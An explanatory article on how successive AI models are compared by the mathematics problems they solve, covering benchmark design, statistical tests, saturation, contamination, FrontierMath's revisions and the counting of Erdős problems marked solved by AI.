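# Comparing successive AI models by the mathematics problems they solve

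## What it means to compare model generations on mathematics problems

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release successive language models (AI systems that produce text), and the people who use or regulate these models want to know how much each release improves on the last. One common way to find out is to give the older and newer models the same mathematics problems and see which ones each solves. A model generation here means one release in such a sequence. A problem set that testers reuse for this purpose is called a benchmark.

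### Relative and absolute measures

Suppose, to take an invented case, that an older and a newer model each attempt the same ten problems.

| Problem | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | – | – | – | 5 |
| Newer model | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | 7 |

The newer model's score of 7 out of 10 depends on which problems were chosen, so it isn't an absolute measure of how good the model is at mathematics. If problems 1 to 4 were replaced with four that neither model can solve, the older and newer models' scores would drop to 1 and 3. If ten schoolbook sums that both get right were added to the original set instead, the scores would rise to 15 and 17 out of 20. A relative measure uses the scores only to rank the models or gauge the gap between them. The newer model leads by two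 problems in all three cases, although adding the sums halves its percentage lead from 20 points to 10. This lead comes entirely from the discordant problems, 5, 6, 7 and 8, each of which only one model solved. With so few discordant problems, the newer model's three against the older model's one could easily be luck. The older model solved problem 6 and the newer one did not, which shows that a model can be ahead overall and still fail where its predecessor succeeded.

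A comparison between models can be sound even when their absolute scores are not. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, ran three models on 492 unsolved conjectures about integer sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30% of them, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. Some of the conjectures probably contain transcription errors that make them easier than their proposers intended, so the 30% may overstate the model's ability. Adamczewski argues that such errors are unlikely to favor one model strongly over another, so the comparison still holds. That seems right for errors that affect every model equally, but some errors affect only certain models. According to the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the research organization found a grading error in one problem of its hardest set and a faulty statement in another in January 2026. When Epoch AI regraded the first problem, it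 credited five model configurations, all of them OpenAI's. The set has about fifty problems, so each is worth about two percentage points.

Both kinds of measure need a denominator, the attempted set, which is all the problems a model was given, including those it failed to solve. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) complains that much of the public evidence lacks this denominator because companies announce their successes but not their failures. He adds that they often omit the number of attempts, the human help and the computing cost. News that a model has solved a famous problem allows a comparison with its predecessor only if someone has given the predecessor the same problem on the same terms.

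### Why mathematics

Testers also compare models on essays and legal advice, but somebody has to judge those results. In mathematics an answer is right or wrong, and often a computer can tell which. Skuse, in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*, says AI researchers favor the subject because it demands precise step-by-step reasoning and answers can be checked rigorously with little effort. Difficulty also has no obvious upper limit, so when models master one level, testers can move to a harder one. For Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems, contributors guessed how long the best-suited mathematician would need to work full time for an even chance of a solution. Their guesses ranged from one to four weeks at the bottom to three to ten years at the top, though many added that such guesses might be no better than noise.

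These comparisons cover only one kind of ability. Epoch AI raises the possibility that mathematics will turn out like chess or Go, unusually easy for machines because it is so formal. A large gain in mathematics would then not necessarily mean a large gain at anything else. The tests are narrow even within mathematics. They start from well-stated questions, so they don't measure the building of new theories, which Tao considers at least as important as solving problems. Recognizing that a question makes no sense is also a separate skill. *Soohak* (2026), a set of 439 new problems by 64 mathematicians, includes some ill-posed ones that a model should decline to answer, and no model tested handled more than half of those correctly.

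The problems used to compare models have become harder as the models have improved. Google DeepMind's Mathematics Dataset of 2019 consisted of automatically generated school questions, such as sums of long decimals. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), thought that models could already do such plug-in calculation, and they collected 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, where the solver first has to find the right idea. Language models then scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. By 2024, according to Skuse, OpenAI's o1 had reached 94.8%, and a year later experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, so competition problems were no longer of much use for comparing the best models. They also had little to do with research, so Abouzaid, Blumberg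 and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, called them an artificial domain and used questions from mathematicians' own work instead. Research-level questions with short answers soon became less useful for comparing the best models too. After 49 mathematicians had written 100 of them in the spring of 2026, the organizers of *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) concluded that exercise-style questions had reached their limits for the best models, though they still gave information about the rest. Manrique, Xia and Szeider (2026), in *SqueezeBench*, report that the maintainers of FrontierMath now consider even its hardest tier saturated, meaning that the top scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish between the models. The remaining option for comparing the best models is to use problems whose solutions are unpublished or not yet known.

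### Three kinds of problem

Problems with a known final answer are the easiest to use, because a program can compare the model's answer, a number or a formula, with the key. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the model may reason and run code at length before it submits a small Python function that returns the answer, which earns one point or none. This method works at any scale and needs no expert once the key exists. The key can be wrong, though. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12 more, together 42% of the set. A model can also reach the right answer for bad reasons. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites earlier work in which models often reached correct answers through incorrect reasoning, which a grader cannot detect from the answer alone. A model can also guess by working out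 a few small cases, spotting a pattern, and assuming that it continues. The blogger vEnhance describes FrontierMath's organizers as ruthless in rejecting problems that could be solved this way.

Research mathematicians mostly want a proof, an argument that establishes a statement in every case it covers, with each step following from definitions or established results. Testers therefore use research problems whose proofs exist but are unpublished. A mathematician solves a problem in the course of other work, keeps the solution off the internet, and gives the problem to the testers, so a model can't look up the solution. Because a statement can have many correct proofs, experts have to read what the model wrote instead of checking it against an answer key. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used ten such problems. Thirty referees read the solutions, at least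 two to each, and sorted them into four grades from essentially flawless to rejected.

Such refereeing is slow and expensive, which keeps the sets small. It is also hard. The referees found that AI solutions tended to explain routine steps in meticulous detail and rush through the difficult ones. The answer to an unpublished problem can also follow quickly from published results. The organizers dropped two candidate problems after preliminary tests with AI models turned up such results.

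Language models can judge proofs in place of referees. *TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 398 theorems from recent computer-science papers without showing them the papers, and accepted a proof if at least two of three model judges passed it. One of the researchers checked ten accepted proofs by hand and found them all correct. This is some evidence that the judges rarely accept incorrect proofs, but the sample is small, and the check did not measure how many correct proofs they rejected.

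An open problem is a question with no known solution when the model receives it. Many are conjectures, statements that mathematicians suspect are true but cannot prove. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. A proof would have to cover all of these even numbers, but a single counterexample, an even number that is not such a sum, would disprove the conjecture. AI models have found counterexamples to important conjectures. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts how, in May 2026, an OpenAI model refuted a 1946 conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

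Open problems have no answer key and no human solution to guide a referee. If the solution is a concrete object, such as a polynomial with some rare property, testers can write a verifier, a program that checks whether a proposed object has that property. Finding the object may be beyond all known methods even though checking it takes seconds. But most open problems do not have solutions of this kind, and sometimes the required object does not exist, so every model fails and testers learn nothing. According to Adamczewski, Epoch AI estimates that 10 to 40% of the problems in its own collection are unsolvable, and it withdrew two in July 2026 because their verifiers could not reliably recognize a correct solution.

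The other route is Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Somebody first translates the statement into Lean, a job known as formalization, and the model must then supply a Lean proof of either the statement or its negation. False conjectures therefore work as well as true ones, and no referee has to check the argument. But the model must write its argument in Lean as well as find it, so it could have the right idea and still score zero. OpenAI's refutation of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), mostly because the argument relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalized.

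Lean also guarantees only that the proof fits the formal statement. A formal statement that differs from what the mathematician meant is called a misformalization. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a public collection of 7,559 statements in Lean, have fixed 291 misformalizations. Sometimes the original wording is at fault. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), Jenne, Brown and colleagues gave OpenAI models 200 conjectures drawn at random from recent papers. The proposed counterexamples included a graph with a single vertex and the trivial group, which has one element. The conjectures were very likely never meant to cover such cases. A proof can also be valid without being worth having. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich notes that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

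### Harness, budget and contamination

Even with the same problems and the same checking, a comparison of two generations can go wrong because of the harness, the software that gives a model tools, splits up the work and calls the model repeatedly. A simple harness might ask for a proof, pass it to a fresh copy of the model for criticism, and repeat. The harness can affect the result as much as the model does. Yang and colleagues got their best result from GPT-5.6 Sol, 23.6% of their theorems over five runs, by using a loop of this kind. The older GPT-5.5 reached 25.4% in a harness that planned and revised a whole network of intermediate steps. Yang and colleagues treat these as separate experiments, with different amounts of search allowed, so the difference does not show that OpenAI's models got slightly worse.

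The budget is the limit on the money, tokens (the chunks of text by which companies meter a model's work) or time that a model may spend on one problem. Adamczewski found that a tenfold increase in spending raised the share of conjectures solved by about ten percentage points, so a carelessly set budget can easily produce a gap the size of a model generation. In the main test of *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each model had $300 per problem, and a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems while four other models solved none. But OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, and the testers calculated its spending at a cheaper model's prices. Attempts that ran to the limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Astra's lead may well be genuine, but its effective budget was larger than the other models'.

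Contamination is the presence of a problem's solution, or something close to it, in a model's training data. It biases comparisons between generations toward the newer model, whose training data is usually more recent and so more likely to include recently published solutions. Letting models search the web has a similar effect. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) found that, on 40 recently solved problems, no model without web access solved more than 7, and that models with access succeeded mostly by finding the published solution. Adamczewski's remedy for contaminated training data is to discard every problem solved before a model's data ends and compare all the models on the remaining problems. This works, but it leaves a smaller set of problems each time.

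## When a problem set can tell two models apart

Problems that are far too easy or far too hard for both models leave the stronger model's lead unchanged, as the ten-problem example showed. Exam designers deal with this using item response theory, a statistical method that puts test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on a single scale. It can also show how much a problem of a given difficulty contributes to a comparison of language models.

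### Difficulty and information

The logistic model of item response theory gives the probability P that a model solves a problem:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the problem's difficulty and exp is the exponential function. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply P rises as ability passes difficulty. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, so only the difference θ − b matters. A model whose ability equals the difficulty solves the problem half the time. With a = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty solves it 73% of the time, and a model two units above, 88%.

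One attempt at the problem gives a²P(1 − P) units of information about θ. The information from separate problems adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability is one over the square root of the total. P(1 − P) is largest, at 0.25, when P is one half, and shrinks toward zero as P approaches 0 or 1. So a problem is most useful for measuring models that solve it about half the time.

Suppose a weaker model has θ = 1, a stronger one has θ = 1.5, and a = 1 for every problem.

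| Difficulty b | P, weaker model | P, stronger model | Gap | Information at θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.982 | 0.989 | 0.007 | 0.018 |
| 1.25 | 0.438 | 0.562 | 0.124 | 0.246 |
| 6 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.004 | 0.007 |

The middle problem separates the models about eighteen times as well as the easy one and about thirty times as well as the hard one. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) builds an economic model of benchmarks on the same idea. In it, an item discriminates best when its difficulty matches the ability of the leading AI models, and contamination reduces how well it discriminates. As AI models improve, benchmarks need harder items, which few experts can write. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing these items rises faster and faster with difficulty, so keeping a benchmark informative becomes more expensive.

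The logistic model makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that a weak enough language model never solves the problem, which is false for multiple-choice questions because the model can guess correctly. This assumption is nearly true for FrontierMath, because Epoch AI required answers, such as large numbers, that a model would have less than a 1% chance of guessing. The second assumption is that each language model has a single level of ability. If an older model solves a problem that a newer one misses, then under this assumption the result can only be luck, but the older model may actually be better at, say, number theory.

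### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that limit, the benchmark has stagnated. The models may share a weakness, or the test may be too noisy or have faulty questions, and a new kind of model may later break the tie. A floor effect is an extreme form of stagnation in which the problems are so hard that nearly every model scores zero.

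Akhtar and colleagues use the index exp(−R²) to measure how close the top five models' scores are. R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. If the five models tie, R is 0 and the index is 1. A gap of 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, gives an index of 0.02. They call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7 (a gap of up to about 0.6 standard errors) and very high when it is at least 0.9.

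The result depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. The usual formula for a score s on n problems is the square root of s(1 − s)/n. They replace n with its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. Suppose the best of five models scores 94% on 400 problems and the fifth scores 90%. With their formula, the standard error of the gap is 8.6 percentage points and the index is 0.80, which counts as high saturation. With the usual formula, the standard error is 1.9 points and the index is 0.01, which counts as low. When they tried the usual formula on their data, the order of the benchmarks changed little (the rank correlation was 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same category, so their ranking is more trustworthy than their count of saturated benchmarks.

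They studied 60 text benchmarks, including FrontierMath and the school-level GSM8K. By their index, 29 showed high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated. Larger ones tended to be less saturated, but this is partly because the index uses a standard error that shrinks as the number of questions grows. Keeping the test questions private seemed to make no difference, but this evidence is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

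The index also cannot separate saturation from stagnation, because it takes the best score so far as the ceiling. Five models that all scored zero would get an index of 1. Telling the two apart requires looking at the scores as well, as Majumdar (2026) did for several types of task in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*. The mathematics benchmarks with a high index all had near-perfect top scores, which indicates saturation, whereas most writing benchmarks had top scores that were bunched together well below the maximum.

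### Counting discordant problems

When two models attempt the same problems, comparing only their totals discards information. The sign test uses only the discordant problems, those that exactly one model solved, because the others are no evidence about which model is stronger. If the models were equally strong, each discordant problem would be equally likely to favor either one. The two-sided exact test gives the probability p, under that assumption, of a split at least as lopsided as the actual one, in either direction.

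If one model wins all k discordant problems, p is 2 × (1/2)^k. A 2–0 result, which was GPT-6 Astra's margin over each of its four rivals on *FrontierMath Erdős*, gives p = 0.5. A 5–0 result gives 0.0625, and 6–0 gives 0.031, which is below the conventional threshold of 0.05. The 3–1 result in the invented ten-problem comparison gives 0.625. To get below the threshold, a model that loses one discordant problem must win at least eight, and a model that loses two must win at least ten. The number of problems on which the models agree has no effect on p, so 6–0 among ten problems is as good evidence that one model is stronger as 6–0 among a thousand, though the difference between the models is probably much smaller with a thousand.

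In the logistic model with a = 1, difficulty affects this test only by changing the number of discordant problems. The odds that the stronger model is the one that solves a discordant problem are exp(θ₁ − θ₂), where θ₁ is the stronger model's ability and θ₂ the weaker's. The difficulty b cancels out, so for the models at 1.5 and 1, the stronger one solves about 62% of the discordant problems at any difficulty. Among 100 problems, about 51 will be discordant at b = 1.25, compared with about three at b = −3 and two at b = 6.

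If the stronger model solves exactly the expected 62% of the discordant problems, the difference is significant once there are about 64 of them. Getting that many takes a set of about 125 problems at the best difficulty, more than 2,200 at b = −3 and more than 3,600 at b = 6. Most sets of research-level problems have far fewer than 125, so they can detect only larger differences in ability.

### More attempts or more problems

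A model often solves a problem on one attempt and fails it on the next. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on the 48 private problems of FrontierMath's hardest tier, one through OpenAI's web app and one through Epoch AI's own harness. Each run solved six problems and together they solved eight, so both runs solved the same four and each solved two that the other missed. Some of this disagreement may be due to the different harnesses rather than luck, but two sets of results can differ on a few problems even when they come from the same model.

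Repeated attempts reduce the effect of this kind of luck. They give a success rate for each problem instead of a yes or no, which can distinguish a model that solves a problem nine times in ten from one that solves it once in ten. They also reveal problems that a model solves only rarely. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports how many problems in the three lower tiers OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent solved at least once as the number of attempts rose.

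| Attempts per problem | Problems solved at least once | Share | Gain from doubling, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 27% | – |
| 2 | 99 | 34% | 6.9 |
| 4 | 117 | 40% | 5.9 |
| 8 | 130 | 45% | 4.8 |
| 16 | 142 | 49% | 4.0 |

The same model gained 22 points from extra attempts alone, so comparing one model's best of sixteen with another's single attempt doesn't show which model is better. The gains shrank with each doubling of the number of attempts. Epoch AI ran 100 more attempts on each of ten unsolved problems, and none succeeded. Some of these problems may have been impossible to get right, because Epoch AI had not yet corrected the errors in its answer key.

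What repeated attempts can't do is show whether a lead would carry over to other problems. Suppose two models each make m attempts at each of n problems, and a tester averages the gap between their solve rates. The variance of this average is

(B + W/m) / n

where B is how much the true gap varies from problem to problem, and W is the variance due to luck when each model makes one attempt. More attempts shrink only W/m, but more problems shrink everything. Take B = 0.09, W = 0.30 and 50 problems. With one attempt per problem, the standard error is 8.8 percentage points. Ten attempts reduce it to 4.9, and no number of attempts can bring it below 4.2. Spending the same effort on 500 problems with one attempt each reduces it to 2.8. The same reasoning applies to the sign test. If one model solves two problems in all ten attempts and another never does, the result is still 2–0 in problems, and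 a tester who counts it as 20–0 greatly overstates the evidence.

Testers who only want to know which model does better on those 50 problems can ignore B, and repeated attempts are enough. Most testers want to know about mathematics more widely, so they need more problems.

### FrontierMath from under 2% to 97.6%

FrontierMath went from too hard to too easy in less than two years. Epoch AI launched it in November 2024 with unpublished problems from more than 60 mathematicians, which would typically take a specialist hours or days. None of the six leading models Epoch AI tested solved more than 2%. These scores showed how far the models were from expert mathematicians, but they were almost useless for ranking the models. Even on a set of 300 problems, 2% is only six, so a model with that score could be told apart only from one that solved none.

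*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, recounts the history of the FrontierMath benchmark. The original 300 problems came in three tiers. Tier 1 roughly matched hard undergraduate and olympiad problems, Tier 2 suited advanced graduate students, and Tier 3 resembled the exploratory research of an early doctorate. Terence Tao thought AI might be unable to solve the hardest of these for several years.

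Models with longer reasoning made progress sooner than that, and in July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, with 50 problems. Most contributors were professors and postdoctoral researchers, who each spent several weeks on a small research project and condensed the result into one question with a checkable answer. The best model scored about 5%. Across all runs, models had solved only three problems, and those solutions relied on correct but poorly justified assumptions. Epoch AI wrote that some problems might remain unsolved for decades.

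By the time of Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, models had solved 20 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems at least once. But the problems had more errors than Epoch AI had estimated at launch, when it reviewed a random sample a second time and concluded that about one problem in 20 needed correction. OpenAI then found more errors than expected during its own tests, as henry recounts, and Epoch AI began an audit, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to flag suspicious problems for mathematicians to check. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

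Epoch AI released the revised version on June 12, 2026, with 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4. It had corrected or removed 43% of the problems in the lower tiers and 38% of those in Tier 4, about eight times the error rate it had estimated at launch.

A problem with a wrong answer in the key works like an impossibly hard one, because every model that solves it correctly is marked wrong. Such errors lower the highest achievable score, so progress on a benchmark can seem to have stalled when models have solved all its sound problems. They also make scores from before and after a correction hard to compare. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4, or 38%, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached 83.0% on the new Tier 4. The rise comes from both a better model and better problems, and separating the two effects would require running both models on the same version.

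According to henry, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2% on the revised Tier 4 and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. In September 2026 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. This means that some model had solved each problem in some run, but not necessarily that any single model had solved them all.

The sign test supports Epoch AI's verdict. Two of the 43 problems are public, and Astra's score of 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the remaining 41. Fable 5's score corresponds to 37 and GPT-5.6 Sol's to about 34. If each figure comes from one run on the same 41 problems, Astra beat Fable 5 by 3–0 (p = 0.25), or by 4–1 (p = 0.375) if Fable 5 solved the problem that Astra missed. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by about 6–0 (p = 0.031) or 7–1 (p = 0.070). So Tier 4 gives little reason to rank Astra above Fable 5. It will be no better for comparing Astra with its successors,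 because even a perfect score would beat Astra's by only 1–0.

Epoch AI can still order these models by combining the results of many benchmarks into one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scores 166 on this scale, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162. But the order depends on the choice of benchmarks. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164.

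OpenAI's access to FrontierMath also complicates comparisons. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and, according to Epoch AI's statement at the launch, owns 300 of the questions and has the solutions to all but a random 50, which Epoch AI withheld. In Tier 4, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20. If OpenAI had trained on the problems it could see, its models would have an unfair advantage over other companies' models. A comparison between two OpenAI models might be less distorted, though the newer one could have benefited more.

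The withheld problems allow a check for such an advantage. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. One would expect the opposite if OpenAI had trained on the answers, although the difference is not statistically significant. The withheld problems may also be easier, which would hide an advantage. Testing whether other companies' models show the same difference would be a better check.

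Scores that OpenAI reports itself need separate caution. When an earlier OpenAI score differed from Epoch AI's, Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different selection of problems. One score came from a version of the problem set with 180 problems and the other from a version with 290.

### Is a harder set always more informative?

Harder problems help once models solve nearly everything, because one model may then succeed where another fails. But the hardest problems available are not always the best for comparing models. In July 2025, Tier 4 was worse for this purpose than the easier tiers. The best model had solved two or three of its problems, so no model could have beaten another by more than 3–0, which gives p = 0.25. ChatGPT Agent, released that month, solved 80 problems in a single run on Tiers 1 to 3, which left plenty of room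 for other models to do better or worse.

A large set of easy problems can also distinguish two models better than a small set of harder ones. If the models at θ = 1 and θ = 1.5 attempt 43 problems at the ideal difficulty, b = 1.25, about 22 will be discordant. If they instead attempt 295 problems at b = −1, where they score 88% and 92%, only 18% will be discordant, but that is about 52 problems, more than twice as many. Since hard problems cost more to write and check, testers with a fixed budget often have to choose between a small hard set and a large easy one.

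Selecting problems because the best models fail them also selects for errors in the answer key. Suppose 5% of the problems in a set have a wrong answer in the key, and a model solves half of the sound ones. About a tenth of its failures are then due to the key. When a later model solves 95% of the sound problems, the faulty ones make up about half of its failures. If a tester collects these failures into a new, harder benchmark, about half of its problems can't distinguish between good models, or even favor a model that gives the same wrong answer as the key.

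Testers also can't be sure in advance which problems will be hard for a model. The FrontierMath tiers reflect mathematicians' judgments, while b in the logistic model depends on what the AI models can do. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one previously unsolved Tier 4 problem, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, the mathematician Jay Pantone judged that two models had solved two of his problems validly but with numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. Another problem was still unsolved at that point, and its author thought the models were getting it wrong because they assumed something plausible without trying to prove it. He had needed to prove it in his own research, and he suspected that a model that tried would find the truth to be more subtle.

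## What it means for an open problem to be marked solved by AI

Now that the best models have saturated FrontierMath's hardest tier, much of the public evidence about them consists of open problems they have solved. Many of these problems come from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions and was a leading figure in 20th-century number theory and combinatorics (the study of finite structures such as graphs). In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, launched a website that catalogs Erdős's questions. The site numbers each question and marks it solved once a person or an AI has proved, disproved or otherwise settled it. Anyone can give a model an open problem from the list and see when a problem's status changes, so the database became an informal scoreboard for AI.

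### Counting solved Erdős problems

Willems has tracked the database since September 2025, and the first and last rows below use his figures from *Erdős problems in the AI era*. The middle row comes from *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026).

| Date | Problems listed | Solved | Not solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 992 | 352 | 640 | 35.5% |
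| January 2026 | 1,179 | 483 | 696 | 41.0% |
| October 17, 2026 | 1,221 | 576 | 645 | 47.2% |

The number of solved problems rose by 224 in about thirteen months, while the number of unsolved ones barely changed because the database was growing. Willems breaks the rise down by month. Editors marked listed problems as solved 177 times. Another 54 problems were already solved when they entered the database, so they raised the total without a new solution. Six problems went back to unsolved, and one disappeared from the list.

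Even the 177 status changes are not a count of AI's successes, because human mathematicians also solve Erdős problems and an editor may update a status long after the solution appeared. Willems warns that the dates do not show which model helped, if any did. Of the 576 solved problems, 313 have a solution in Lean.

The rate at which problems are marked solved is also a poor guide to the models' ability. Editors marked 28 problems as solved in January 2026 and 22 in April, but only one between September 9 and October 17. The models had not become weaker, and OpenAI released results on hundreds of other open problems during those weeks. Updates may have lagged behind the proofs, and most of the easier problems had probably been solved by then. A model of constant ability will solve fewer and fewer problems from a list that it and others have already worked through.

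### What the label "open" can hide

In Bloom's database, the label "open" is closer to a report of a failed search than a claim that nobody knows the answer. Feng and colleagues quote an earlier description of the label, according to which it roughly means that at least one professional mathematician looked for a published solution on the internet and did not find one.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. He later deleted the post, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing publications, which was useful because mathematicians had missed them. A problem's status changes to solved whether a model finds an existing solution or produces a new one, but finding one is evidence of skill at searching the literature, not at proving theorems.

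Two months later Feng and colleagues, a team from Google DeepMind and several universities, tried all of the roughly 700 problems then marked open and published what happened to all the answers. They used Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think model. The part of the agent that checks proofs written in ordinary language passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, reduced these to 27 serious candidates, which specialists then examined in detail. Twelve of the 212 remained ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, the team judged 137 fundamentally flawed.

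| What counts as solved | Problems | Share of the 700 attempted |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own check passed the answer | 212 | 30% |
| The answer was technically correct | 63 | 9.0% |
| It was correct and addressed the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| It was also apparently new, at least in part | 5 | 0.7% |

Aletheia's solve rate was 9% or 0.7%, depending on how one defines solving an open problem. If one company reported all its technically correct answers and another reported only its new ones, the first company's model could seem twelve times as successful even if the two models were equally good.

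Fifty of the 63 correct answers solved a misstated or misread version of the problem Erdős meant to ask, and that version was often trivial. Usually a technical term had more than one accepted meaning and nobody had told Aletheia which one the website used. In other cases the website or Erdős had left out a condition. For problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a nontrivial question as the website worded it. The website had copied the wording accurately from a paper by Erdős, but the paper's formulation was flawed.

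This difficulty remains even when problems are stated formally. *FrontierMath Erdős* describes an earlier project in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on 353 Lean statements drawn from Erdős problems and resolved nine. Those nine statements came from seven problems, of which the agent unambiguously resolved only four. One of the other three asked about the "density" of a set. The agent disproved the statement under one meaning of density and proved it under another, and a third version is still open.

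Another eight of Aletheia's 13 meaningful answers were to problems whose published solutions had been overlooked. For five of them, it pointed to the existing solution. For the other three, it worked out an argument, and the team later found an earlier published solution. One of these three, problem 397, turned out to be a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Another was answered in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, whose writers seem not to have known that they were answering a question Erdős had posed. Feng and colleagues read the agent's reasoning logs for these three and found no sign that it had copied a solution. They could not rule out that the model had absorbed one during training, which they call "subconscious plagiarism."

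The remaining five answers seem to be new, but the team judged that none was worth a research paper on its own and that some were at the level of graduate exercises. They find it highly plausible that people worked out the same solutions years ago and didn't think them important enough to publish. Before the final literature search, the team had counted nine new solutions. That search and working out what each problem was supposed to mean took longer than checking the mathematics.

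Bloom has criticized the use of his database as a benchmark for similar reasons. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, which he wrote with Tom Adamczewski, he notes that the problems vary hugely in difficulty, importance and the effort mathematicians have put into them. Many that AI solved had been forgotten until the website made them popular, and solving them took only simple modifications of well-known techniques. He makes an exception for the unit distance conjecture (number 90) and numbers 146 and 183, all three of which were famous in their fields and the subject of numerous papers. The tally gives these three the same weight as the forgotten problems.

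The scoreboard can also omit real solutions. Tao reports that problem sites, including Bloom's, already hold dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably correct, but no expert has volunteered to check a substantial number of them, and some submitters have said they aren't qualified to check their own.

### From more problems solved to a stronger model

Suppose that a newer model has solved twenty open problems and its predecessor eight. To conclude that the newer model is stronger, one has to assume all of the following:

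1. Neither model could have learned the solutions, or most of their content, from its training data or the web.
2. The solutions are correct and answer the questions that the proposers meant to ask.
3. The models had the same amount of human help.
4. They attempted the same problems, or equally difficult ones.
5. They had the same budget and comparable harnesses.

The Aletheia study shows how often solutions are correct but not meaningful. The other assumptions correspond closely to four shortcomings that Tao finds in the public evidence about AI and mathematics: contamination, undisclosed human help, reporting bias and undisclosed costs. *FrontierMath Erdős* adds a fifth, that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems.

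Reporting bias does the most damage to a comparison of totals. If the newer model solved its twenty problems after attempting 2,000, and the older one solved its eight after attempting 100, the older model had eight times the success rate. A reader who sees only the successes can't tell this case from one in which both models attempted the same 100 problems. Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon in September 2026 that mathematicians cannot find a clear boundary between the problems AI can solve and those it can't, partly because the technology changes so fast, but also because AI companies refuse to disclose their negative results.

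A total of problems solved by AI can combine results that took very different amounts of computing, even when they come from one company. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, took 10,000 agents and millions of dollars' worth of computing, according to a Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The company says that a single agent with a single prompt produced almost all of the results it released a month later.

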